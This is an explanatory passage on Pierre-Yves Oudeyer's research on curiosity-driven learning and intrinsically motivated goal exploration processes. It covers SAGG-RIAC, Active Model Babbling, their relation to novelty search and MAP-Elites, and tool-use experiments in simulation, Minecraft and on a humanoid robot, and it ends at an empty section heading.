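# Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and intrinsically motivated goal exploration processes (IMGEP)

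## From rewarding better predictions to choosing goals, 1991 to 2016

Intrinsically motivated goal exploration processes (IMGEPs) are a family of algorithms for agents that learn without an assigned task. The agent, which is a robot in most of the early work, sets itself a goal, tries to reach it, and records what happened so that the attempt can also help with other goals. *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* (Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer, 2017) set out the framework, and Forestier, Portelas and colleagues published a revised version under the same title in 2022. The ideas behind it come from research on artificial curiosity that goes back to 1991, and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer contributed to much of that research.

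Oudeyer worked at the Sony Computer Science Laboratory in Paris from 1999 to 2007 and then headed the Flowers team at Inria, the French national research institute for digital science. He took from child development the question of how a learner with no assigned task decides what to practise.

Oudeyer (2018), in *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, uses a thought experiment to explain why the question matters. A baby, eight or nine months old, sees a box of sweets on top of a piece of kitchen furniture. The baby cannot stand up yet, does not know what a tool is, and sees chairs as obstacles. If the baby only tries to get closer to the sweets, it will crawl to the foot of the furniture, stretch out an arm and get stuck, because getting any closer requires first moving away to fetch a chair. Oudeyer advises the baby to forget the sweets and go back to playing. A few months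 later, the child can walk, push chairs around and climb on them, and the problem has become easy. The thought experiment covers a particular class of problems, those in which success is rare or small improvements lead the wrong way.

### What a curious agent should reward itself for

A policy is a rule, fixed by a list of parameters, that produces a robot's movements. For a robot arm on a table near a ball, the parameters might set how fast each joint turns at each moment. A rollout is one time-limited execution of a policy. When it ends, the agent computes an outcome, a list of measurements describing what happened, such as how far the ball travelled and in which direction. The outcome does not include a score for how good it is. In reinforcement learning, the standard way of training a machine by trial and error, an engineer provides that score by defining a reward, a number that might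 grow with the ball's speed. An intrinsic reward is a number that the agent computes from its own records and uses to decide what to try next.

An agent rewarded for surprise can get stuck on things it cannot learn to predict. Suppose the agent predicts where the ball will go and receives a reward equal to its error. This works well at first, since the largest errors tend to lie where the agent knows least. But if there is a die next to the ball, the agent ends up throwing the die forever. The ball becomes predictable and stops producing reward, while the best possible guess about a fair die is still wrong five times out of six after a million throws. Real environments contain many things that a robot cannot learn to predict. Baranes and Oudeyer (2013), in *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots*, mention variables that a robot cannot observe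 and relationships that its learning method cannot represent. They add that the space of possible movements is far too large to learn in a lifetime.

The solution is to reward the agent for reducing its prediction error instead of for the size of the error. The error stays high on the die and low on a task the agent has mastered, so neither brings a reward. The agent is rewarded only where its predictions are improving. In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of artificial curiosity, proposed rewarding progress in prediction, and Oudeyer credits him with the idea. The learning-progress hypothesis applies it to living learners. It holds that children find an activity interesting because of how quickly they are currently improving at it.

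Forestier and colleagues, in the 2022 version of the IMGEP paper, illustrate the effect with five imaginary goals. They plot the agent's competence at each goal, from 0 for chance level to 1 for perfect, against practice time. Three of the curves rise at different speeds and then level off. A fourth stays flat because practice changes nothing. The fifth is for a goal the agent cannot reach, such as moving an object it has no control over, and estimated progress on that goal is noisy but low. An agent that follows the slope of these curves starts with the fastest-rising goal, turns to the two slower ones as the first levels off, and leaves the flat one alone. It therefore practises easy goals before hard ones without anyone designing a curriculum. The curves are drawings, not measurements. A real agent has to estimate each slope from a few noisy attempts, and it will waste some of its time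 on goals it can never reach.

Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner turned the principle into a working robot system, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, which they published in 2007 and tested on a Sony robot dog on an infant's play mat. The robot learns to predict the results of its actions. The system divides the space of situations and motor commands into regions, records the prediction errors in each, and rates a region as more interesting the faster its errors are falling. The robot then favours commands from the more interesting regions. Baranes and Oudeyer write that this drew the robot towards regions of gradually increasing complexity.

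The evidence that people explore this way is favourable but mixed. Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, let 382 people divide 250 trials freely among four guessing games, one of which was random and so impossible to learn. A model that combined each player's recent success rate with the recent change in that rate predicted choices better than either quantity alone, and it was the best model for over 70 per cent of players. Players guided by progress were also more likely to master all three learnable games than players who simply sought low success rates (64 against 35 per cent). However, the average weight on progress was only slightly above zero and varied widely between people, and participants told to prepare for a test spent more time on the random game than on any other. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration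 in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, found that 102 four-year-olds preferred activities that were newer to them and offered more progress. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, compared 26 children, 24 adults and several artificial agents in Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft, without giving the human players any objective. They measured entropy (how widely a player's visited situations are spread), information gain (how new the player's combinations of situation and action are) and empowerment (how much control the player's actions give over what happens next). Adults who scored higher on any of the three had explored further; among children this held only for entropy and empowerment. The adults also got further than agents trained on entropy or information gain. The study therefore supports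 intrinsic motivation in a broad sense, but it did not measure learning progress and so does not test the learning-progress hypothesis. Among ten children who talked to themselves while playing, those who more often voiced goals achieved more in the game, although it is unclear which caused which.

### Choosing goals instead of movements

The 2007 system chooses among movements, and improving the reward cannot fix the problems this causes. Baranes and Oudeyer estimate that a later refinement of the system stays efficient only up to nine or ten control dimensions, because it needs many samples in every region before it can compare regions. Bodies have more dimensions than that, and most of the space is not worth sampling. In a 2017 example from Forestier and colleagues, a wheeled robot can push a ball, but most settings of the policy's parameters produce a movement that never touches it. Many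 of the remaining settings duplicate one another. A robot that explores by choosing among movements may therefore learn ten ways of pushing the ball forward before it learns to push it in any other direction.

In goal exploration, the arm from the earlier example picks a position for the ball, searches its records for the rollout that brought the ball closest to that position, and tries a slightly altered version of the same policy. Rollouts that missed the ball are poor starting points for almost any such goal, so they drop out of the search, and practice concentrates on the small part of the parameter space where the ball moves. The agent explores two or three dimensions of ball position instead of dozens of dimensions of joint movement. It also learns from failed attempts, because if it aims right and the ball rolls left, it has still recorded a way to push the ball left. Even an impossible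 goal, such as a position outside the room, can yield a useful record. The method needs a first contact with the ball, which still has to come from chance or from practice on something else.

Matthias Rolf, Jochen Steil and Michael Gienger called this kind of exploration goal babbling in 2010, by analogy with the motor babbling of infants. Their robot learned to control its arm by trying to reach points on a grid. Baranes and Oudeyer note that the experimenters fixed the grid and the order of the points, and that the grid already marked the limits of the robot's reach. Baranes and Oudeyer wanted the robot to choose the points and find the limits by itself. They outlined their system, SAGG-RIAC (for Self-Adaptive Goal Generation), in 2010 and described it in full in 2013.

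SAGG-RIAC applies the curiosity of the 2007 system to goals. In the arm experiment a goal is a position for the hand, and the competence of an attempt is the distance left at the end divided by the distance at the start, with a minus sign in front: 0 means that the hand arrived and −1 that it got no closer. The system divides the space of goals into regions, splitting a region whenever it has collected a set number of attempts. For each region it takes the most recent attempts and computes

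interest = |sum of competence over the older half − sum over the newer half| ÷ number of attempts.

In about 70 per cent of cases the robot picks a region with a probability that grows with its interest and draws a random goal inside it. In 20 per cent it draws a goal from anywhere, and in 10 per cent it chooses a goal in an interesting region, close to an earlier one that went badly. Because interest depends on the absolute value of the change in competence, a loss is as interesting as a gain. Baranes and Oudeyer justify this with the example of a robot that breaks a limb and has to notice that its old skills no longer work. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi argue for the same choice in models of human curiosity in *Why learning progress needs absolute values* (2024). But in one run, this choice led the arm to spend a phase aiming almost exclusively at places it could not reach, because its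 average competence there was dropping.

The main experiment used a simulated arm with 15 joints, moving in a plane, whose geometry the robot did not know. Baranes and Oudeyer compared four ways of exploring: goals chosen by competence progress, goals chosen at random, random movements, and movements chosen by falling prediction error, the older form of curiosity. They ran each method 15 times and tested how close the hand then came to 100 reachable positions not used in training. When the robot could reach nearly all the goals on offer, both goal-based methods clearly beat both movement-based ones, and competence progress beat random goals. The older form of curiosity did worse than random movement. For this arm, choosing goals instead of movements mattered more than the method used to choose them.

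The benefit of choosing goals by competence progress depended on how much of the goal space was out of reach. With a goal space about nine times as large as the reachable area, this method still outperformed every other after 200,000 small movements (p = 0.002 for the 15-joint arm). With a space 100 times as large, it was the only method that learned efficiently, because a robot with random goals spent most of its time trying to reach places it could not. At 400 and 900 times, it did worse than random movement. Baranes and Oudeyer concede that a person still has to set rough limits to the goal space. The advantage of goals also depends on the robot's body. On an arm with only seven joints, random movements did better than random goals for much of the run.

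They obtained similar results with a simulated four-legged robot whose gait had 24 parameters and whose goals were places to walk to and directions to face. After 10,000 trials, the robot that followed competence progress had reached 7.5 units sideways, compared with about 2.5 for the other three methods. They also ran a less formal test on a physical arm with eight joints and cheap motors, whose movements carried 20 per cent noise on average. Its goals again settled inside the reachable area after the 57th.

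Each of these robots had only one thing to control, a hand or its own position. In 2016 Forestier and Oudeyer used a scene with several objects, in which a simulated arm could discover how to move some of them with two different tools. Goal babbling works poorly in such a scene when a single goal space covers all the objects, so they gave each object its own. The agent first picks an object and then a goal for that object. In the active version of the algorithm, it picks the object by learning progress. The 2017 framework kept this division by object. Oudeyer describes the work as a model of how children discover tools. An arm that practises moving a stick will eventually hit a toy with it, and the agent starts from the record of that accident when it next sets itself the goal of moving the toy.

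## The goal exploration algorithm and its relation to evolutionary search, 2017 to 2022

In SAGG-RIAC and the 2016 tool-use agent, a goal describes where something should go. Forestier and colleagues' framework keeps the same cycle of choosing a goal, trying it and storing the result, but a goal can be anything the agent can score.

### Goals as fitness functions

In the notation of the 2022 version, τ is the full record of a rollout, with every state and action from start to finish, and g is the list of numbers that specifies a goal. Each goal has a fitness function f_g, which scores how well a rollout achieved it. If the goal is to bring a ball to position g, the obvious score is minus the distance by which the ball missed:

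f_g(τ) = −‖g − final position of the ball‖

A perfect rollout scores 0, and worse ones score below it.

Because the function takes in the whole rollout, it can express more than a final position. The wheeled robot that Forestier and colleagues describe in the 2017 version measures three things after each rollout: how far and in which direction the ball moved (d1), how close the robot came to a wall (d2) and how much energy it used (d3). A goal consists of a target movement for the ball, d_g, and two weights, α and β, and its score is

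α·exp(−‖d_g − d1‖²) + β·d2 + (1 − α − β)·exp(−d3²).

With α = 0 and β = 1, only keeping away from the walls counts. With α = 0.5 and β = 0, moving the ball accurately and saving energy count equally, and the walls do not matter. The robot gets a new task whenever it draws new values, so one formula supplies endless goals. But an engineer still has to write the formula, and in the experiments with real robots the engineer also provided the goal spaces from which the robot chose its goals.

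The framework's main assumption is that the agent can compute f_g(τ) for any goal and any stored rollout, at any time, without a new rollout. The agent can therefore evaluate how well a rollout made for one goal would have served another, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning the reward usually arrives step by step and concerns only the current task. Some goals may be unachievable, and the agent does not need to know which ones.

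The 2017 and 2022 versions use different terms for this idea. The 2017 version calls goals "parameterized reinforcement learning problems" and defines success as achieving a high average reward, after as few rollouts as possible, on test goals the agent doesn't know during learning. The 2022 version calls goals fitness functions, a term from evolutionary computation, and judges the agent mainly by the diversity of what it has learned to do. The scoring function has the same role in both. The revision's theoretical addition is the claim that the framework also covers quality-diversity algorithms, a family of evolutionary methods.

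### The exploration loop and the final policy

An IMGEP runs two loops side by side. The exploration loop gathers experience, and each pass through it has six steps:

1. The agent observes the context, meaning the state of the scene before it moves.
2. It chooses a goal g.
3. It chooses policy parameters that look promising for g in this context, usually with some random variation.
4. It executes the policy and records the rollout and its outcome.
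5. It computes the fitness of the rollout for g, and from that an intrinsic reward.
6. It stores all of this and updates its rules for choosing goals and policies.

Fitness measures how well the rollout achieved the goal, whereas the intrinsic reward measures how useful it was to practise that goal. If the intrinsic reward is learning progress, a goal that the agent achieves perfectly every time has high fitness but no intrinsic reward. The framework does not prescribe a particular intrinsic reward. Forestier and colleagues list novelty of outcomes, falling prediction error and rising competence as options, and use rising competence in their experiments.

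The other loop uses the stored data to train a final policy, which a person would later use to achieve a particular goal. The two loops are separate because they can learn at different speeds. During exploration the agent has to learn from each rollout immediately, and covering many goals matters more than achieving any one exactly. The final policy has to be accurate, but it can learn slowly in the background, for instance with a deep neural network. The published experiments do not test this separation, because they use the same simple method in both loops, and the final policy is the exploration policy with the random variation switched off.

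### Reusing stored rollouts

That simple method is population-based. The agent trains no network on its experience. It keeps a list of every rollout, with the context c′ in which it began, the policy parameters θ and the outcome. Given a new goal g in context c, the 2017 version looks for the entry that minimises

(fitness for g)² + ‖c − c′‖².

Suppose the goal is to push a ball 0.8 metres. In one stored rollout, the ball started from its present position and moved 0.5 metres. In another, it moved 0.8 metres but started 0.6 metres away. The mismatches are 0.3² + 0 = 0.09 and 0 + 0.6² = 0.36, so the agent picks the first rollout, despite its shorter push. The starting position counts because a movement that suits a ball somewhere else may miss this one. The agent then adds random noise to the policy's parameters, executes the altered policy and stores the result. The list of rollouts is empty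 at first, so the agent begins with random policies, and the 2017 version kept using them in a tenth of its rollouts. The 2022 version alters only the part of the movement after the target object starts to move.

The framework allows more elaborate searches. In an appendix to the 2017 version, Forestier and colleagues suggest fitting a local model that predicts the fitness of nearby parameters, then optimising on that model before the robot moves. An optimiser can also test its candidates on the robot itself, but this takes far longer.

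Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) used failed attempts differently in *Hindsight Experience Replay*. Their method trains a single neural network that takes the current situation and a goal as input. After each attempt, it stores every step twice, once with the original goal and once with a goal that the attempt did achieve, and recomputes the reward for the second goal. Training on these relabelled steps gives the network examples of success even if it has never reached a goal it was set.

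A toy problem shows how much relabelling can help. The agent flips one bit at a time in a row of n bits and receives −1 at every step until the row matches a target. With 40 bits, it will practically never reach the target by chance, so all its rewards are identical and it has nothing to learn from. A standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm solved the problem only up to 13 bits, while the same algorithm with relabelling solved it up to 50.

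Hindsight Experience Replay relabels old attempts to create training data. The population-based IMGEP leaves old attempts unchanged and searches them when a new goal comes up, so it can reuse a successful push after a single rollout, without any training. However, the agent can only repeat or alter policies it already has, whereas a network can combine what it has learned about many goals. Forestier and colleagues acknowledge that a collection of frozen policies generalises less well. They also call Hindsight Experience Replay "passive and offline" and their own approach active and online. "Passive" is slightly overstated, since the retrained network produces the next attempt and so affects what the agent explores. But in the experiments of Andrychowicz and colleagues, the experimenters set the distribution of goals, and the method, unlike an IMGEP, has no procedure for deciding which goals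 are worth practising.

### How the agent chooses an object

Active Model Babbling (AMB), the main IMGEP algorithm in both versions, makes this decision in the same two stages as the 2016 agent. It first picks an object based on learning progress, then draws a random goal for that object.

To measure progress, the agent tries a goal g and finds the earlier attempt whose goal and context were most similar. It then scores both rollouts for the new goal:

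progress = f_g(new rollout) − f_g(earlier rollout)

If the goal is to move a joystick to 0.8, and the earlier attempt left it at 0.3 while the new one brings it to 0.6, the scores are −0.5 and −0.2 and progress is 0.3. The agent measures progress only in the 20 per cent of rollouts that it runs without exploration noise, because in the other 80 per cent a bad result might only be due to a bad random alteration. A static object always ends up where it began, so both scores are the same and progress is zero. For an object that moves by itself, gains and losses roughly cancel over many attempts.

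The agent keeps a running average of progress for each object. One time in five it picks an object at random, and otherwise it picks in proportion to average progress. The random picks let it notice when an object that used to be beyond its control becomes controllable. On the physical robot, Forestier and colleagues replaced the proportional rule with a flatter one, in which an object's weight is exp(its average progress ÷ the sum of all the averages), or zero if its average is not positive. With three objects, the two rules give:

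| Object | Average progress | Chosen, proportional rule | Chosen, exponential rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.05 | 27% | 37% |
| Joystick | 0.15 | 67% | 56% |
| Distractor | 0 | 7% | 7% |

If measurement noise raises the distractor's average from 0 to 0.001, its share under the exponential rule rises from 7 to about 25 per cent, because exp(0) is already 1. Under the proportional rule, its share stays at about 7 per cent. The robot's surroundings included randomly moving objects whose estimated progress was low but not always zero, so the robot may have lost some practice time under the exponential rule.

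AMB is simpler than SAGG-RIAC in two respects. It keeps one progress estimate per object instead of dividing each goal space into regions, so it can ignore an object the robot can't control, but it can't ignore the unreachable goals for an object the robot can control. It also uses the signed change in competence instead of the absolute value, so a robot with a broken limb would lose interest in the objects it could no longer move.

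Random Model Babbling (RMB) is the same algorithm as Active Model Babbling (AMB), except that it chooses the object at random. It still sets goals and reuses old rollouts, so comparing the two shows how much learning progress contributes.

### Novelty search

Researchers in evolutionary computation had arrived at similar methods by a different route. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly selects candidates from a population of solutions, usually those that score best on an objective, and alters them at random. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) argued that this often fails for ambitious objectives, because the objective may not reward the stepping stones that lead to it. Oudeyer's example of the baby and the sweets illustrates the same difficulty.

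Lehman and Stanley's algorithm, novelty search, ignores the objective and selects candidates whose behaviour differs most from anything found before. It measures a candidate's novelty as the average distance to its nearest neighbours in an archive of past behaviours. The user chooses which features of behaviour to compare. Lehman and Stanley report that novelty search reached the exit of a deceptive maze in significantly fewer evaluations than a search that rewarded getting closer to the exit. They also report that it evolved two-legged walkers that went further than those evolved for distance, but they caution that it won't solve every problem.

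Forestier and colleagues argue that novelty search is effectively an IMGEP, provided that the algorithm can generate the behaviour space and its distance measure itself. Each point in the behaviour space becomes a goal, and the goal's fitness function is minus the distance to that point. If the agent draws a random goal and alters the stored behaviour nearest to it, the goal will often lie outside the region explored so far. The nearest stored behaviour will then be on the edge of that region, where novelty is high. Picking random goals should therefore tend to select the same candidates as picking novel behaviours.

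That is a heuristic, and how well it holds depends on how the agent draws its goals. Suppose an agent has thrown a ball 1, 2 and 3 metres. If it draws goals evenly between 0 and 10 metres, every goal above 2.5 metres is nearest to the longest throw, so it picks that throw 75 per cent of the time. If it draws them between 0 and 3 metres, it picks the longest throw only 17 per cent of the time and the shortest 50 per cent. Novelty scores do not depend on the goal range, so the two methods can select quite differently from the same three throws. Scored by mean distance to their two neighbours, the throws get 1.5, 1 and 1.5, so selection in proportion to novelty picks them 37.5, 25 and 37.5 per cent of the time.

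Chenu, Perrin-Gilbert and colleagues (2021), in *Selection-Expansion*, independently worked out how goal exploration relates to novelty search. When goals are random, goal exploration selects a stored behaviour with probability proportional to the volume of its Voronoi cell, the region of points closer to it than to any other stored behaviour. Rapidly exploring random trees, an algorithm for planning a robot's path, use the same selection rule. Novelty search corresponds to another path-planning algorithm, expansive spaces trees, which favours isolated points. Both search methods keep an archive, select something from it and alter it, but novelty search keeps only the most novel candidates for the next population, whereas goal exploration can return to any earlier behaviour.

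The difference showed in two simulated tasks. In the first, an arm with four joints threw a projectile. Chenu and colleagues made only tiny changes to policies and limited control of the throw to a single time step, so that similar policies gave similar throws. Goal exploration spread across the reachable area faster, while novelty search spent many generations filling in the middle. The second task was a maze with walls that the agent could not perceive. The methods performed about equally for roughly 500 generations, then novelty search pulled ahead. It covered the whole maze after about 2,500 generations, when goal exploration had reached roughly 90 per cent of it. A slight change to a policy that gets deep inside the maze often sends the agent into the first wall. Novelty search overcomes this problem because its population moves on from the early corridors, whereas goal exploration kept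 choosing policies that were stuck there. Both methods beat random search.

The results do not carry over to AMB, because they cover only two small tasks and the goal-exploration agent had a single goal space and no measure of learning progress. They are still evidence against treating novelty search and random goals as interchangeable. In a related result, *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search* (2022) reports that novelty search became unreasonably slow when it could draw new parents freely from its archive, because progress then depended on rare draws. Guiding those draws with an additional score greatly improved coverage.

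Chenu and colleagues also point out that random goals require someone to set the boundaries of the goal space, which isolation-based selection does not. The early goal-babbling robots had the same limitation, and Rolf (2013), in *Goal babbling with unknown ranges*, proposed that the robot instead pick a random direction in goal space and generate its goals along it. Rayyes and Steil, in *Goal Babbling with Direction Sampling for simultaneous exploration and learning*, extended the method from a simple planar arm to a humanoid robot.

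### MAP-Elites and quality-diversity

Quality-diversity algorithms extend novelty search with a measure of how well something is done. Cully and Demiris (2017), in *Quality and Diversity Optimization*, describe the aim of these algorithms as a large collection of solutions that are both diverse and high-performing.

MAP-Elites is the best-known example. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, explain it with robot design. The user chooses a measure of quality, such as speed, and some features of interest, such as height and weight. The algorithm divides the possible combinations of height and weight into cells and looks for the fastest robot in each. It starts with random designs and places each in its cell. It then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, alters a copy of the design in it, and measures the new design's speed, height and weight. The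 new design goes into the cell for its height and weight if that cell is empty or holds a slower one.

An altered design can therefore improve a cell far from its parent's. Mouret and Clune call this goal switching, and cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for individual cells than separate searches for each cell did. *AI-GAs* (2019) describes goal switching as essential to the success of quality-diversity algorithms. An IMGEP agent does much the same when it reuses a push that went the wrong way.

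Forestier and colleagues write MAP-Elites as an IMGEP by treating each cell as a goal. The goal's fitness function returns a solution's quality if the solution falls inside the cell and zero otherwise. Picking a random occupied cell is then the same as picking a random goal that has already had non-zero fitness, and altering the best solution so far is what an IMGEP would do anyway. The translation works for the basic version of MAP-Elites, as long as quality is always positive. But the resulting agent never aims at a cell it has not already reached, and a near miss gets the same score as a distant one. Ordinary goal exploration routinely targets unreached goals and uses the distance to them to decide where to start.

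The translation also leaves open where the quality measure comes from. In MAP-Elites the user supplies it, and Forestier and colleagues accept that this makes quality-diversity a different concept from intrinsically motivated exploration. They say it would become an instance if the algorithm generated the measure itself. Their own agents also depend on people for the features they measure, so the difference is smaller than one might expect from the word "intrinsic". Still, once those features are in place, the agents can measure closeness to a chosen target without further instruction, whereas a MAP-Elites user who describes robots by height and weight must separately specify that they should be fast.

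Cully and Demiris, who work on evolutionary search, also proposed a framework, which covers MAP-Elites and a version of novelty search in which similar solutions compete on quality. They used it to devise new selection mechanisms, which outperformed all the other algorithms they tested. Forestier and colleagues did not test their translations in a comparable way, since their experiments include neither novelty search nor MAP-Elites as a control. The closest comparison they include is an agent that draws random goals from one large space covering every object at once, which they describe as similar to novelty search.

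## Tool-use experiments in simulation, Minecraft and on a real robot, 2017 to 2022

Forestier and colleagues tested Active Model Babbling (AMB), which picks objects by learning progress, in three settings. In each, the agent can reach some objects only by using another object as a tool, but it doesn't know this at the start. The algorithm treats a stick or a joystick as one more object on a list that also includes the agent's own hand.

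### The three environments

The simplest setting is a two-dimensional simulation of an arm with three joints and a gripper. Two sticks lie within reach, one with a magnet at its tip and one with Velcro. If the gripper closes near a stick's handle, the arm picks the stick up, and if the tip then touches a matching toy, the toy follows the stick. There are three magnetic toys and three Velcro toys, but only one of each kind is close enough to reach. Ten of the 15 objects are distractors, which the agent perceives but cannot affect: the other four toys, four fixed squares, and a cat and a dog that wander at random.

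The second setting is a course in Minecraft. The agent has ten seconds per rollout to cross an arena with water holes that it cannot climb out of. On the way it can pick up a shovel, which is useless, or a pickaxe, which breaks the five diamond blocks further along. Behind the blocks, a cart stands on a track with a slope at each end. The agent has to keep pushing the cart to get it up a slope, because ramming it at full speed is not enough. Three of the eight objects are flowers that serve as distractors. Each policy is a small neural network with 1,411 parameters, which the agent changes at random instead of training the network in the usual way.

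The third setting uses a physical robot, a Poppy Torso, which is an open-source humanoid with 3D-printed parts. It moves its left arm in front of two joysticks. The right joystick steers a smaller robot, a Poppy Ergo, which can push a tennis ball around a sloping arena, while the left one controls nothing. When the ball rolls fast, a ring of lights turns on, and when it hits the edge, it produces a sound whose pitch depends on the ball's position. To make a sound, the humanoid has to move the right joystick so that the Ergo hits the ball hard enough. Eight of the 15 objects are distractors: two other robots that move at random and six things that never move, including the humanoid's right hand.

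Forestier and colleagues measure exploration by dividing the possible final positions of each object into cells and calculating the share of cells the object reached at least once during a run. The magnetic stick, for example, has a grid of 100 by 100 cells. For the diamond blocks, they count how many of the 32 combinations of broken and intact blocks the agent produced, and for the cart, they count the different outcomes. Some cells cannot be reached, so the percentages are better for comparing algorithms than for judging how much of the task an agent mastered.

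They compared AMB with five controls:

- Random Model Babbling (RMB) picks the object at random.
- The flat agent draws random goals from a single space that covers all objects at once.
- The target-only agent sets goals only for one hard object: the magnetic toy, the cart or the ball.
- The agent with a hand-made curriculum practises with the objects in an order that the engineers chose, from easy to hard, and skips the distractors.
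- The random agent executes random policies and sets no goals.

In the simulated arm experiment, each condition had 100 runs of 100,000 rollouts. In Minecraft, AMB and RMB had 42 runs each and the other conditions had 20 each, and every run lasted 40,000 rollouts. The robot experiment had 23 runs with AMB, 16 with RMB, 12 with the hand-made curriculum, 8 with the flat agent and 6 with each of the other two conditions. Each robot run lasted 20,000 rollouts. The paper gives 100,000 in one sentence about significance tests, but its graphs stop at 20,000 and its discussion also gives 20,000.

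### How practice with one object leads to the next

All three settings contain chains of stepping stones. Forestier and colleagues measured the strength of each link by counting how often one object moved in rollouts where the agent had a goal for another.

The Minecraft experiment shows most clearly why the links between steps matter. In 800,000 rollouts, a random policy picked up the pickaxe in 0.04 per cent, broke a block about twice (0.00025 per cent) and never moved the cart. An agent that set goals for its own position found the pickaxe about 10 per cent of the time. When the agent practised with the pickaxe, it broke blocks in about 1 per cent of rollouts, and when it practised with the blocks, it moved the cart in about 8 per cent. Each step is likely enough to happen many times within a run, although the whole sequence almost never happens by chance.

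In the real-robot experiment, practising with the right joystick moved the toy robot in 23 per cent of rollouts, whereas practising with the hand or the left joystick rarely moved it. The right joystick was harder to find. Practice with the left joystick was the best way to reach it, touching it 3.3 per cent of the time, even though the left joystick is useless as a tool. Practice with the hand was less effective as a step towards the left joystick. It hit that joystick in only 0.2 per cent of rollouts, compared with 2.9 per cent for random movements, so the robot's first contacts happened mainly by chance.

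In the simulated arm setting, practice with the hand moved the magnetic stick in about 1.5 per cent of rollouts, but practice with the stick moved the toy in only about 0.1 per cent, the lowest such rate in any of the settings. Many runs therefore made little progress with the toy.

AMB's estimates of learning progress rose in roughly the order of these chains. In the simulated arm setting, progress was highest first for the hand, then for the sticks and then for the toys. In two example runs in Minecraft, the agent discovered the cart after 14,000 and 26,000 rollouts and then began to make progress with it. On the real robot, however, estimated progress with the hand stayed high throughout. Forestier and colleagues attributed this to the form of the goals. They used an object's whole path as the goal because a joystick springs back when the robot lets go, so its final position gives no information.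 There are a great many hand paths to learn, and the robot kept improving at them.

### Results on the robot and in simulation

In 2017, Forestier and colleagues tested an earlier version of the robot setup, with three trials of 5,000 rollouts per condition. Each movement took five seconds, so the movements in one trial took about seven hours. AMB and RMB explored about equally well. Three trials per condition were enough to detect only a large difference, so this result neither supports nor rules out a benefit from learning progress.

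The results were clearer in the 2022 experiment, where AMB covered significantly more than RMB for both joysticks, the ball, the light and the sound, but not for the toy robot. The change could be due to the larger number of runs, but the later runs were also four times as long, used 20 policy parameters instead of 32, and altered stored movements in a new way.

The medians below for all three settings are percentages of cells or combinations reached, except those for the cart, which are numbers of different outcomes.

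| Object | Random | Target-only | Flat | RMB | AMB | Hand-made curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic stick | 0 | 0 | 11 | 36 | 61 | 67 |
| Magnetic toy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Pickaxe | 6 | 7 | 15 | 35 | 45 | 51 |
| Diamond blocks | 3 | 3 | 11 | 77 | 84 | 100 |
| Cart (outcomes) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 162 | 360 | 787 |
| Left joystick | 4.7 | 3.3 | 0.1 | 18 | 22 | 26 |
| Right joystick | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 11 | 18 | 17 |
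| Toy robot | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Ball | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Light | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Sound | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 1.6 |

AMB's lead over RMB varies a great deal. For the ball, AMB reached about 110 of 10,000 cells and RMB about 100. For the light, AMB reached about 36 of 1,000 brightness levels and RMB about 18. In Minecraft, AMB was significantly ahead for every object, but individual runs differed widely. The middle half of AMB runs produced between 56 and 886 cart outcomes, and the middle half of RMB runs between 5 and 409.

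Forestier and colleagues also tested whether the trained Minecraft agents could move the cart and the pickaxe to chosen positions, using 1,000 targets for the cart and 800 for the pickaxe. AMB agents had moved the cart to many more places during training, but their lead was small when they had to move it to a chosen one. The median AMB agent reached 11 per cent of the cart targets and the median RMB agent 9 per cent, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.09). For the pickaxe, the figures were 45 and 40 per cent, and the difference was significant. Some of the pickaxe targets were impossible to reach.

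The target-only agents did about as badly as the random ones. Until the ball first moves, all stored rollouts are equally useless for reaching ball goals, so the agent has no basis for preferring one policy over another. Forestier and colleagues conclude that exploring many objects is "vastly more efficient" for learning to control a target object than practising with that object alone. Their results support this for tasks where the agent gets no feedback from the target until it has used a tool correctly. They did not test a target-only agent with intermediate rewards, such as one for bringing the hand closer to the joystick.

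An engineer who knows the chain of objects can teach it directly, as the hand-made curriculum did. Forestier and colleagues describe the curriculum's exploration efficiency as similar to AMB's, which is fair for the simulated arm. On the robot, AMB was significantly better for the right joystick and the sound. In Minecraft, the curriculum had a higher median for every object and more than doubled AMB's figure for the cart, but its lead over AMB was not significant in the test with target positions. The case for AMB is strongest when nobody knows the chain in advance.

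### Learning progress and distractors

RMB wastes every rollout in which it sets a goal for a distractor, unless it learns something useful by chance. In the simulated arm setting, these rollouts make up two thirds of its practice. AMB loses only about 13 per cent of its rollouts to randomly chosen distractor goals, and a few more to noise in its progress estimates for the cat and the dog.

To test the effect of the ten distractors, Forestier and colleagues reran both algorithms in the simulated arm setting without them. RMB then explored about as well as AMB. Adding the distractors clearly reduced RMB's coverage but did not significantly reduce AMB's.

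Learning progress therefore helped in this setting by steering the agent away from objects it could not control, but not noticeably by ordering the ones it could. AMB moved from the hand to the sticks to the toys, as the "automatic curriculum" in the paper's title suggests, but RMB explored as much by switching among the same objects at random. Random switching can work because an agent that has discovered the stick will return to it regularly and can build on every earlier success.

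The distractor test covers only the simulated arm. Three of the eight objects in Minecraft and eight of the 15 on the robot were distractors, so the same explanation could account for much of AMB's lead in those settings, but nobody has separated the two effects there. The finding resembles the arm experiments of Baranes and Oudeyer, in which choosing goals by progress was especially valuable when much of the goal space was out of reach. This benefit matters because a robot in an ordinary room perceives many things that it cannot move, and it has to find out which ones unless its designer can list them in advance.

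### Altering only the end of a movement

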